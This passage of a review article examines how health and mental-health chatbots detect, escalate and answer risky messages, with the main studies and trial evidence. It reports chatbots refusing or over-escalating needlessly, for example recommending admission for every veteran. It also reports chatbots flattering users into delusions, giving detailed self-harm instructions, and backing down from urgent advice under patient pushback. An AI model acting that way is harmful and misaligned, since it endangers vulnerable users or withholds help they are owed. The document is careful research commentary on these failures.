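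The four w's are weights. If R reaches an upper threshold, the software escalates, whatever action the model selected. If R is between a lower threshold and the upper one, and the model selected an answer, the software replaces the answer with a request for clarification. In all other cases the model's selection stands. Zheng and colleagues set the weights and thresholds using the tuning episodes, giving a missed escalation five times the penalty of a needless one.

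As an invented example, suppose the weights are 0.25 for doubt, 0.5 for conflict, 0.5 for missing information and 0.75 for high risk, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7. A patient asks for a refill of her blood-pressure tablets, and the model chooses to answer with a confidence of 0.9. Doubt therefore contributes 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. The outcome depends on what else the text contains:

| Additional text | Detector that fires | R | Action |
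|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.025 | Answer |
| "Dose not stated" | M | 0.525 | Ask for clarification |
| "I've had shortness of breath since Tuesday" | H | 0.775 | Escalate |
| "I've been fighting for air since Tuesday" | None | 0.025 | Answer |

With these weights, low model confidence could trigger something only when a detector had also fired, because even zero confidence would add only 0.25 to R. For example, if the dose was missing and the model's confidence was 0.2 or lower, R would reach 0.7 and the software would escalate instead of asking. In the audit, the confidence term added little, because rules without it did as well as the full score for four models and better for the fifth.

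On the test episodes, the rules cut missed escalations to between 12 and 24 percent. They also escalated 7 to 17 percent of the episodes that did not need it, up from 2 percent or less. Some of these false alarms were phrase-matching errors, such as the pattern for a numb arm matching letters inside "pharmacy, lot number". The rules also did poorly on kinds of work they had not been tuned for. When Zheng and colleagues tuned the thresholds on three kinds of work and applied them to the fourth, the share of missed escalations reached 50 percent for evidence lookup.

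The detectors' main weakness, shown in the last row of the invented table, is that they miss paraphrases. The audit tested this with 30 pairs of phrases, ten for each detector. One phrase in each pair was a trigger, such as "shortness of breath", "does not match" or "not stated". The other was a paraphrase, such as "dyspnea", "is inconsistent with" or "unspecified". The detectors caught all 30 triggers and none of the paraphrases.

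The zero partly overstates the problem, because the team deliberately chose paraphrases that the patterns did not contain, and real patients would sometimes use the trigger words. But the test does show that the detectors relied on particular phrases, and the person who wrote those phrases had already seen the scenarios. The good results on the 320 episodes are therefore weak evidence of how the detectors would handle messages from anyone else. A replacement that compared meanings recognised 90 percent of the paraphrased symptoms, 60 percent of the conflicts and 30 percent of the signs of missing information. The test included no harmless phrases, so the replacement's false alarm rate is unknown.

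The audit carefully tests how models behave, but it involved no real patients, so it did not measure whether patients come to harm. One member of the team decided the right action for every episode, and no clinician checked the decisions. The 320 test episodes are variations on only 32 scenarios. On the 274 episodes with a single acceptable action, the benefit of the rules disappeared for Qwen3.5-9B. The team tested no frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

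### Do larger models do better?

Other tests from 2026 suggest chatbots do better when the danger is obvious. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) gave five large models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, 861 health questions. A model failed if it gave specific guidance when it should have asked, abstained, escalated or refused. When questions lacked details, the failure rate was 5 to 36 percent for urgent ones and 73 to 96 percent for those that seemed harmless.

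The second range is less alarming than it looks, because a hasty reply to a low-risk question usually does little damage. But it suggests that the models respond more to signs of urgency than to gaps in their knowledge. The man who feels wonderful on three hours' sleep shows no sign of urgency, so a chatbot would probably treat his message as low-risk.

A prompt that encouraged caution helped all five models, unlike in the audit of small models. It lowered failure rates by 4 to 8 percentage points across all 861 questions, and Claude Opus 4.7's failure rate on the urgent ones fell from 12 to 4.5 percent. Physicians had designed a further 191 questions to provoke unsafe answers. One described a five-year-old with classic signs of appendicitis and asked for notes discharging the child until morning. Without the cautious prompt, the models failed on 59 to 91 percent of these questions. The prompt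 lowered those rates by 9 to 20 points, but every model still failed on more than half. LLMs scored the answers in this study, and three of the five models were fairly old.

Handler and colleagues also removed the correct option from multiple-choice medical questions and told the models that they could abstain. The models still picked a wrong option 53 to 82 percent of the time. This may be partly because tests have rewarded guessing for years. The problem persists in newer models. Of the 1,373 questions given to GPT-6 Sol, 162 had "I don't know or cannot answer" as the correct response, and the model chose it for 14 of those.

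How often a model declines to answer depends on how the option to decline is worded. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answer to difficult published cases with different ways of declining. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" about half the time, "I don't know" 25 percent of the time and "I need assistance" 20 percent of the time, although any of the three would have avoided a wrong answer. "I need assistance" is the closest of the three to escalation, and the 17 models chose it least often on average. The study also found that the gap between picking right answers and declining wrong ones generally widened as models got bigger.

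Much of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which are poorly suited to testing conversation. *CliniCARE-Bench* had 16 systems search hospital records, and they gave a definite verdict in 21 to 55 percent of the cases that called for an indeterminate one. They made the opposite mistake, declining when the record settled the question, in 7 to 17 percent.

The most encouraging results come from simulated conversations. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon's health AI team, tested ten models on 1,200 simulated patients who wanted appointments, prescriptions or advice. The pass rate for triage, which includes checking how urgent a problem is before acting on a request, ranged from 32 percent for the weakest models to 88 percent for the strongest. The best models failed on clinical safety in only 1 to 3 percent of cases, but those failures included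 omitting crisis resources in an emergency. A panel of LLMs did the scoring here too, and its scores were usually close to clinicians' scores.

Models escalate at different points partly because they have different standards for how likely a decision must be to be right. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) separated this standard from a model's ability to estimate how likely it is to be right. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be in tasks such as loan approval, and recorded when each model handed over the decision. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions at an accuracy of about 53 percent, and the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. Neither size nor model family predicted the standard, so a company that changes models may change its escalation policy without realising it.

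Training can fix the standard. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to compare the expected costs step by step, and it then made the right choice almost every time, even on a task it had not trained on. But the model needed to be told the accuracy. When it wasn't, it made up estimates, and its score fell to about 84 percent. A clinical chatbot has no such figure for an unforeseen message.

Abstention tests also don't measure whether a clinical chatbot recognises that a question is outside its remit. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used AbstentionBench, a large collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, and lists its six reasons why a question may be unanswerable: missing context, an answer nobody knows, a false premise, a matter of opinion, an unclear request and an answer that has changed since training. The question that prompted Therabot's advice about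 sexually transmitted disease was outside its remit but answerable, so a model with a perfect score on such a test could have given the same advice.

### New kinds of case

A high score for any of these detectors is evidence only about the kinds of case in the test. The detector may also do well on a new kind, particularly if it uses an LLM, but the score doesn't guarantee it. Adding that kind to the test would still leave the detector's performance on other untested kinds uncertain.

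Mathematicians have studied a version of this problem in which a program sees only familiar examples and must then tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang and Li, 2024) proves that, under several sets of conditions, no program can learn to do this reliably. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that it can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap, however many familiar examples the program sees.

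Any finite set of examples is compatible with endlessly many boundaries between what is in scope and what is not. Nora's line about drawers describes ordinary insomnia in unusual words, while the cheerful message about three hours' sleep may indicate mania. If a sleep chatbot's training messages contain nothing like either one, their absence doesn't show which one is in scope.

Detection becomes possible if engineers can make certain assumptions about the unfamiliar cases, for example that they are all at least a fixed distance from the familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well because real data and benchmarks often have such helpful properties. A recipe request is far enough from an ordinary sleep complaint to satisfy the distance assumption, but a message that differs from one only in its mood may not be.

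Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a procedure that never accepts an out-of-scope case, because it accepts a message only if it would be in scope under every possibility consistent with the examples so far. If engineers assume only that the two groups don't overlap, the procedure accepts only exact copies of messages it has already seen, so it would reject Nora's message because she mentions drawers.

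## What do tests show about chatbots in clinical situations they were not built for?

Patients see a chatbot's reply, not how it classified their message, so researchers have tested the replies, using messages from people in crisis, written cases and simulated patients. Most of these tests involve general-purpose models not built for clinical work.

A reply can go wrong in several ways. Take the man who feels wonderful on three hours' sleep:

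- The chatbot may not recognise the danger, and suggest hobbies for his extra hours.
- It may recognise the danger but take the wrong action, for example by saying that this can be a sign of mania and that he could mention it at his next annual check-up.
- It may give advice beyond its remit, such as a dose of lithium.
- It may raise needless alarm, for example by sending another user, who slept badly before an exam, to the emergency department.

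These failures need different remedies. Better detection won't help a chatbot that has already named the danger and then told the man to wait.

### Single messages from people in crisis

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 2,044 messages from 12 public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. An LLM, GPT-4o-mini, found no crisis in 1,231 of the messages and sorted the rest into six kinds of crisis, including suicidal thoughts, self-harm and panic. The team sent each message to each model three times, with no instructions and no earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists, practitioners and academics with personal experience of mental health problems had helped to write.

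Most replies were good, and all five models averaged above 4.5. The overall rates of harmful replies were low too, but they include all the messages that showed no crisis. Leaving those out, which the paper's counts make possible, roughly doubles the rate for most of the models:

| Model | Harmful replies, all messages | Crisis messages only | Suicidal thoughts | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
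| GPT-5-nano | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.8% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 17.5% |

The choice of model matters a great deal. Many of Grok 4 Fast's harmful replies opened with a warning and then gave detailed instructions for the dangerous act. Some replies that offered help were of little use because they listed American crisis lines, even though the team ran the tests outside the United States.

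All five models had trouble with indirect messages. One person wrote that they had drafted a farewell letter, then asked for a checklist of everything else to do before they were gone. GPT-4o-mini replied with a checklist for leaving a job, including an exit interview and the return of company property. Yet when asked to classify the message, the same model chose suicidal ideation.

So a model can identify a danger when it is instructed to look for it, but overlook the same danger when it is only replying. This supports having a separate risk check, even if the same LLM does both jobs. The reverse also happens. In the audit of Ash, the conversational model caught most of the confirmed cases that the classifier had missed.

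The study's main weakness is its reliance on GPT-4o-mini, whose labels matched those of individual experts only 74 percent of the time on average. The four experts also agreed only moderately with one another. GPT-4o-mini scored its own replies too, but this doesn't seem to have helped it, because its average score was the lowest of the five models.

### Judging how serious the risk is

A chatbot can refer everyone who mentions suicide to a crisis line without judging how much danger each person is in. Clinicians have to make that judgment, and the studies Elbarbary and colleagues reviewed suggest that chatbots get it right only when the answer is obvious.

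The most rigorous study in the review, by McBain and colleagues, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Experts had sorted the questions into five levels of risk. ChatGPT and Claude answered every very-low-risk question directly, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. Between these extremes, risk level made no clear difference to whether they answered. ChatGPT and Claude also directly answered some questions that could help a person end their life. The experts must have rated these questions below very high risk, since both chatbots declined the questions at that level.

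Whether a chatbot answers directly is a crude measure, because a direct answer may be what a worried parent needs and a refusal can leave a suicidal person without help. Gemini's odds of answering directly were about a tenth of ChatGPT's, which may have made Gemini safer on the dangerous questions and less useful on the rest.

Another study in the review compared chatbots with mental health professionals on cases involving military veterans. The chatbots underrated the most acute cases and overrated the least acute. GPT-4o recommended hospital admission for every veteran, which would include everyone who needed it but wouldn't help a clinician decide whom to admit.

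Professional judgement is an unreliable standard here. Elbarbary and colleagues note that predictions based only on traditional risk factors do little better than chance. When a chatbot disagrees with experts about an intermediate case, the experts may be wrong. Giving out dangerous information is much stronger evidence against a chatbot, because people can recognise that mistake without predicting anything.

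In the review, none of 29 commercial chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. A chatbot that researchers had built on GPT-4, using an established crisis intervention method, did well on all six measures in its own test. Elbarbary and colleagues conclude that clinical design matters more than the underlying technology. They may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence because the 29 products faced a different test, and the six measures included ease of use and overall satisfaction.

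### Partner violence, substance misuse and psychosis

Chatbots did much better in Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026), *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*. The team surveyed 180 people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse, and turned their answers into written cases. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet both identified the type of risk in all 180 cases. Their severity ratings matched the participants' own in 84 percent of cases for GPT-4 and 81 percent for Claude. Later, 111 of the participants read a model's response to their own case. Of these, 86.5 percent agreed with the actions it suggested and 71 percent felt understood.

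The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. Each case plainly described one main kind of risk, often in someone who had already come to a clinic for help. All the cases came from people with one of the three problems, so the test could not show whether the models would raise false alarms on harmless cases. The participants also rated the accuracy of the written versions of their experiences at an average of only 3.2 out of 5.

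In a more realistic experiment, research assistants acted out 40 of the cases in chats with a therapy chatbot called Amanda, starting with everyday complaints and revealing the danger after a few turns. A second LLM watched the conversation, and when it detected a risk, a third LLM took over and worked through a fixed list of questions. The system asked all the required questions in the suicide cases, 95 percent of them in the partner-violence cases and 87 percent in the substance-misuse cases. It sometimes skipped questions when a person said they no longer used a drug, without finding out how long ago they had stopped. In one partner-violence case, it broke off the questions to ask what would help the person feel safer, which a good clinician might also have done.

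Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) reached a far less favourable conclusion in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They collected the advice that ten clinical guidelines and therapy manuals give to therapists, such as not to go along with a client's delusions, and tested models current in April 2025, including GPT-4o, on some of it. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking. Larger and newer models had the same problems, even though the team had put the guidelines' main themes into the models' instructions to give them the best chance of responding well.

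Moore and colleagues think sycophancy is the likely reason the models encouraged delusions. A sycophantic chatbot might agree with a user who believes that her neighbours are sending her messages through the radiator.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Vowels and colleagues mostly gave the models a case to assess or a list of questions. Moore and colleagues tested how models respond to the person, which is also what GPT-4o-mini got wrong with the farewell letter. Moore and colleagues add that their experiments cover only part of good therapy and shouldn't serve as a benchmark.

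The guidelines also have gaps. Only one of the ten documents warned therapists against enabling mania, so a company that built its safety tests from the other nine could easily leave out users with signs of mania, such as the man who sleeps three hours a night.

### Urgent and non-urgent cases

Tests outside mental health often concern triage. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for the general public, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it soon afterwards on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations.

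*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians, reports that the chatbot did well on cases of moderate urgency but underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of true emergencies and overestimated that of 65 percent of non-urgent cases. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was.

ChatGPT correctly identified classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). It did badly on diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and on emerging respiratory failure. In cases where symptoms were played down, the odds of less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high. Digital Health Insights describes a case of early respiratory failure in which ChatGPT explained the danger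 and then advised the patient to wait.

ChatGPT Health also displays a banner with links to crisis hotlines when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. heise online's *ChatGPT Health* reports that the banner reliably appeared after vague, passive statements, but usually did not appear when a patient described a concrete plan and supplied normal laboratory results. Those results have no bearing on suicide risk, but they may have made the message resemble a routine medical question.

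The scale partly explains why the errors cluster at the two ends. Emergency is the top level and non-urgent is the bottom, so a chatbot can only err by rating emergencies too low (under-triage) or non-urgent cases too high (over-triage). A chatbot that leans towards the middle of the scale will therefore do worst at both ends. In the published peer review of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer thought the lean probably came from the distribution of cases in the training data.

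A replication has since cast doubt on the size of the figures. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), researchers in Australia ran the same 60 cases through six frontier models, using four formats. The original failure rate was not stable across the models, and much of it depended on the answer format and on how scorers converted prose answers into one of four levels.

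For example, a chatbot might tell a breathless patient to see a doctor today and to call an ambulance if her breathing gets any harder. One scorer might count this advice as urgent and another as emergency. If the chatbot had to choose a single level, it might pick either.

The replication can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. It also doesn't show that ChatGPT Health gave good advice to the patient with respiratory failure. But it does mean nobody should quote the 52 percent as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. That figure is the result for one product, in one format, early in 2026. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, from Mount Sinai, where the original team works, also notes that updates may change the product.

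### Routine requests that hide a problem

Many patients who need urgent care don't ask for it. In Vatanparvar and colleagues' PatientAgentBench, which uses simulated patients, even weak models reliably escalated clear emergencies. The hardest cases were routine requests from people with complicated illnesses. For example, a patient who takes several medicines and has worsening symptoms and suicidal thoughts on record might ask to change pharmacy. A nurse would probably ask a question or two first, but the models often just processed the request.

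The simulated patients' personalities affected performance more than the severity of their illness or any other factor tested. Models triaged worst when patients were terse, stoic or sceptical and volunteered little. Some of the weakest models gave correct urgent advice and then toned it down when the patient objected. General ability did not guarantee good triage. Gemini 3.1 Pro's triage was rated a pass in 36 percent of conversations, compared with 60 percent for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

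Two of the tested models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were also the judges, and they came first and second. The judges scored safety more strictly than the clinicians who reviewed a sample of the same conversations, so the pass rates probably aren't too high overall. The ranking is less certain, because a judge may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own.

In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), a team led from Google, studied the first interview a psychiatric patient has with a clinician. They wrote 256 simulated patients designed to provoke mistakes. Some concealed a crisis behind a minor physical complaint, while others invented symptoms or refused the care they needed. The model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, under-triaged 30.5 percent of these cases. After the team trained it on practice interviews with other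 simulated patients, that fell to 12.9 percent.

These percentages apply to patients who were trying to mislead the model, so they don't predict how often it would fail with ordinary patients. The results in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) predict this even less, because software kept altering medical questions that models had answered correctly until most of the answers became wrong.

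### Which failures have shrunk

The strongest models now have little trouble with plain statements of danger. The models tested in *Between Help and Harm* include two small ones from OpenAI, released about a year apart. The older one, GPT-4o-mini, often told suicidal users that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed. The judge gave 27 percent of its replies to suicidal messages a middling score, mostly for this sort of answer. The share for GPT-5-nano was 0.4 percent, and its replies usually included crisis lines and some first steps. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that this fits OpenAI's claims to have improved its safeguards.

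Chatbots had trouble recognizing indirect signs of danger in every study that tested for this. In PatientAgentBench, the best models offered crisis resources when patients stated suicidal thoughts but missed hints in the context. The routine requests showed a related problem, because the models had the patient's record and still didn't ask questions.

In both the ChatGPT Health study and the escalation audit, chatbots also recognised a danger and then did too little about it. The psychiatric intake study allows a rough count of how often this happens. Before training, its model missed warning signs in 28 of the 256 cases but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 78. So in at least 50 cases, it noticed or asked about the warning signs and still under-triaged the patient. After training, it missed warning signs in 16 cases and under-triaged 33, so it made the same error in at least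 17.

These counts depend on automated scoring, but they suggest that better detection would have prevented fewer than half of the under-triaged cases. Output guardrails wouldn't have helped much either. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter can block a harmful prescription, but when a model fails to escalate, there may be no harmful text to block.

Stronger models also seem less likely to give dangerous advice outside their intended scope. The weakest model in PatientAgentBench, Qwen3-Next-80B, told some patients to stop a prescribed medicine without suggesting they check with their doctor. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, declined to arrange a beta-blocker for a patient whose asthma made it risky. In the psychiatric study, training reduced unsafe treatment recommendations from 6.2 to 0.8 percent of cases.

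However, these tests mostly catch advice that is medically dangerous, and many of them would pass sound advice that was outside a chatbot's remit.

The evidence on needless alarm is inconsistent. ChatGPT Health rated most non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, and GPT-4o recommended hospitalizing every veteran. But in *Between Help and Harm*, more than 99 percent of each model's replies to messages without a crisis got high scores. The task may explain the difference. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked for a level of urgency, and a model that has to pick one may choose a higher one as a precaution. A model replying to a sad message can respond kindly without escalating. Too few of these studies measured false alarms in both old and new models to show whether false alarms are becoming rarer.

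Better instructions can also reduce these failures. PatientAgentBench tested an existing model with rewritten instructions that told it to screen patients before acting on their requests. The model's pass rates rose to nearly 99 percent on every measure, including triage. This is better evidence for clinical design than the comparison of commercial products with a research chatbot, because the underlying model stayed the same. But the researchers wrote the instructions after studying failures on the benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on problems the benchmark doesn't contain.

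### From test patients to real ones

Single-message tests can't show whether a chatbot would have asked the right question on its next turn, or forgotten a warning from ten turns earlier. Conversations in PatientAgentBench averaged 6.5 turns, and the role-played chats with Amanda averaged about 22. Both are more realistic than single messages, but much shorter than the exchanges some people have with a chatbot over weeks.

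None of these studies can show whether safeguards weaken in long chats, because none gave the same model the same disclosure early in some conversations and late in others. But some models withdrew urgent advice when a patient objected, so a correct reply early in a conversation may not last.

Simulated patients also make chatbots look better than they are. Schmidgall and colleagues ran the same 60 cases twice, once with psychiatrists playing the patients and once with an LLM playing them. The trained model took a median of 60 turns per interview with the psychiatrists and 16 with the simulated patients. The same automated scorer gave higher marks when the patient was simulated, and the apparent benefit of training was more than 50% larger.

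Both versions showed that training helped on average, so simulated patients can be good enough for deciding which of two models is better. But they were poor at showing which cases it helped. Each case's improvement in one version correlated only weakly with its improvement in the other (0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A developer who used the simulation to find the patients most at risk would probably have picked the wrong ones. Psychiatrists playing patients also differ from real patients because they know which symptoms matter, even when their script tells them to hold something back.

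Results from real users are sparser and mixed. In an earlier study of Amanda that Vowels and colleagues cite, the chatbot identified risk in only a minority of the cases where a human reader did. Its strong results in the role-played chats came after the team had added the LLM that checks for danger. That LLM may well have improved the results, but the role-played cases were also tidier, which may have helped too.

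In a survey of 1,006 student users of Replika, a companion chatbot, 3 percent (about 30 people) said it had halted their suicidal thoughts, according to Elbarbary and colleagues. A benefit on this scale could matter a great deal, but the survey can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and the reviewers rated the survey's risk of bias as high.

Even a low failure rate matters when many users are in crisis. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them sent one message and the chatbot failed as often as GPT-5-nano did on suicidal messages, about 0.35 percent of the time, it would send roughly 4,200 harmful replies a week. The real number could be much higher or lower, because ChatGPT runs on other models and its users' messages differ from those in public data sets.

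In a US survey that Moore and colleagues cite, more than half of the people who had used LLMs for mental health support found them helpful, and 9 percent had received replies that were dismissive, incorrect, offensive or otherwise bad. These figures can't establish how well chatbots handle clinical situations they were not built for, because users can report only the failures they notice. The man who sleeps three hours a night, for example, would probably have been delighted with his list of hobbies and reported no problem.

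## Why is there so little good research on these failures?

Researchers have to look for the failures that users don't notice, and few have done so. Some obstacles, such as the rarity of serious failures, are hard to avoid, but others come from choices that trial teams and companies could change.

### What the reviews count

In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of generative chatbots built for mental health. Only two, the trials of Therabot and of Woebot's generative version, had a formal process for recording adverse events. None of the 21 defined an adverse event, and most reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. The reviewers think crises and safety failures most likely went undetected.

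Other reviews found much the same. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 studies. Three briefly mentioned possible harms, and none systematically checked how its chatbot behaved with high-risk users. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) covered apps and websites for young people as well as chatbots. Of its 37 studies, 12 described how they assessed adverse events.

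*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found no study that attributed a serious adverse event to a chatbot that teaches CBT. This offers little reassurance, because many of the studies didn't report adverse events at all.

Adverse events are common even when a treatment is harmless, because people fall ill and have bad months anyway. Munir and colleagues cite an estimate that more than one in ten participants in randomised trials have an adverse event. So if a trial of 100 people reports none, the team probably didn't look very hard. Adverse events are also harder to detect when no clinician is involved. A therapist may notice that a patient seems worse or has stopped coming, but someone who gets worse while using an app may just stop opening it, and the trial team will record a dropout.

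Few studies involve real patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies of LLMs published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. The other 3,561 used simulated scenarios or exam-style tasks. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 29 articles on the risks of using these chatbots for mental health support. Eighteen tested replies to written cases or benchmark questions, and two examined exchanges between patients and chatbots. None established whether a bad reply made the user's mental health worse.

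Even the existing trials can't show which kind of chatbot fails more often. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, pooled nine studies of rule-based chatbots and six of LLM-based ones. They measured benefit as a standardised difference, which is the gap between the chatbot and control groups divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

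| | Rule-based chatbots (95% interval) | LLM-based chatbots (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

The LLM-based chatbots have higher average effects, but the intervals are so wide that the true effect on depression could be anything from serious harm to an implausibly large benefit. The comparison is also mostly indirect, because the studies generally tested a chatbot against a self-help book, human care or no treatment rather than the other kind of chatbot.

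Better estimates of these quantities still wouldn't be enough, because average symptom scores are almost useless for detecting rare failures. If 99 users feel a little better and the chatbot congratulates the hundredth on needing only three hours' sleep, the average still improves. The hundredth user may even contribute to the improvement, since a person who is becoming manic can score very well on a depression questionnaire. Du and colleagues also excluded studies of people at risk of suicide or with psychotic or bipolar disorders, so this user probably wouldn't have been in their data.

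The balance of research is not shifting much either. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) counted 11,628 records on medical LLMs in PubMed, the main index of medical research, between January 2023 and June 2026. Quarterly output rose 45-fold, but only 2.5 percent of the records were randomised, controlled or prospective studies, and that share did not rise over the last five quarters. Among records about safety guardrails, the share was 0.7 percent.

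### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a chatbot seriously harms a proportion p of its users, and that what happens to one user doesn't affect another. The chance that a trial of n users sees no harm at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, near enough. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the following limits for a trial in which nothing goes wrong:

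| Users with no serious event | Highest rate the trial leaves open |
|---|---|
| 81 | 3.7%, or 1 in 27 |
| 300 | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row shows the generative group in *Safety and User Experience*, the Woebot trial. None of its 81 users was seriously harmed in two weeks, but that result can't rule out a rate of one in 27, though nobody supposes the true rate is that high. Even at the rate in the last row, an app with a million users would harm 100 of them, and a trial would need about 30,000 users to rule out a higher rate.

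Even a trial of 30,000 people is too small to show how a chatbot handles an unusual situation, because only the participants who were in that situation count towards the sample size. If 0.07 percent of participants showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT's users, a trial of that size would include about 21 of them. If the chatbot replied well to all 21, it could still be failing about 14 percent of such users. In a trial of 81 people, the expected number is 0.06, so most trials of that size would include nobody with these signs.

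The rule also assumes that the event never happens without the chatbot. But people attempt suicide and go into hospital whether or not they use an app, so researchers usually have to compare two rates. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 would have a certain crisis during the study anyway, and the chatbot raises that to 2 in 1,000. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. Therabot's trial had 210 people in total, and *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes it as the most rigorous trial of a generative therapy chatbot so far.

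This largely explains why researchers rely on invented messages. They can write a thousand suicidal messages in a week and measure the chatbot's failure rate quite precisely. But they learn only how it replies in situations they thought of, not what happens to people afterwards.

### The people and months that trials leave out

Trial teams usually turn away the people most likely to have a crisis. Five of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed excluded people because of suicidal thoughts, and Therabot's trial also excluded people with severe depression, mania or psychosis. This is reasonable, since nobody should test an unproven chatbot on someone in danger without good safeguards. But trial staff screen people before they start. Once the product is on sale, the only barrier for the same people is often a paragraph in the instructions, so the rate of adverse events in the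 trial may be far lower than the rate among the product's users.

The same thing happens in other areas of medicine. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of diagnostic systems exclude the patients who would test those systems hardest. When AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients, clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Each patient had a single main complaint, and a physician watched every conversation and could stop it.

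Sivanathan and colleagues describe another study, in which an AI system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3 percent of the cases where the system's confidence passed a set threshold, and in 87 percent of the others. The study excluded patients whose diagnosis was broadly uncertain. Sivanathan and colleagues accept that such precautions can be responsible, and the research teams mostly stated them openly. But the headline figure is misleading when people quote it as though it covered the excluded patients.

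Short trials miss harm that takes time to develop or be noticed. Most of the trials that Du and colleagues pooled lasted between one week and one month. The Woebot trial lasted two weeks and had no follow-up. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a review that found no substantial benefit for depression or anxiety at three months, so the good effects may fade.

*A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* shows how much the length of follow-up can matter. This trial, at a children's hospital, compared a version of Woebot for teenagers with clinician-led group CBT. It recorded two adverse events in each group, none serious or attributed to the treatment. Researchers learned of both events in the Woebot group from check-ins with parents at eight weeks, after the teenagers had lost access to the app. If the trial had stopped when treatment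 did, it would have recorded one event in the therapy group and none in the Woebot group, making Woebot look safer than it was. The comparison means little with numbers this small, but most chatbot trials stop before a check-in like that could happen.

### Private logs and outdated models

Companies could avoid many of these problems because they already have conversations in which millions of people brought unforeseen situations to chatbots. Outside researchers can rarely read them. OpenAI used its own classifiers to estimate how many users show signs of crisis, and Diel and colleagues point out that no outsider has verified the estimates. The audit of Ash that found a private code for self-harm was possible because most of the team worked for the company that makes the chatbot.

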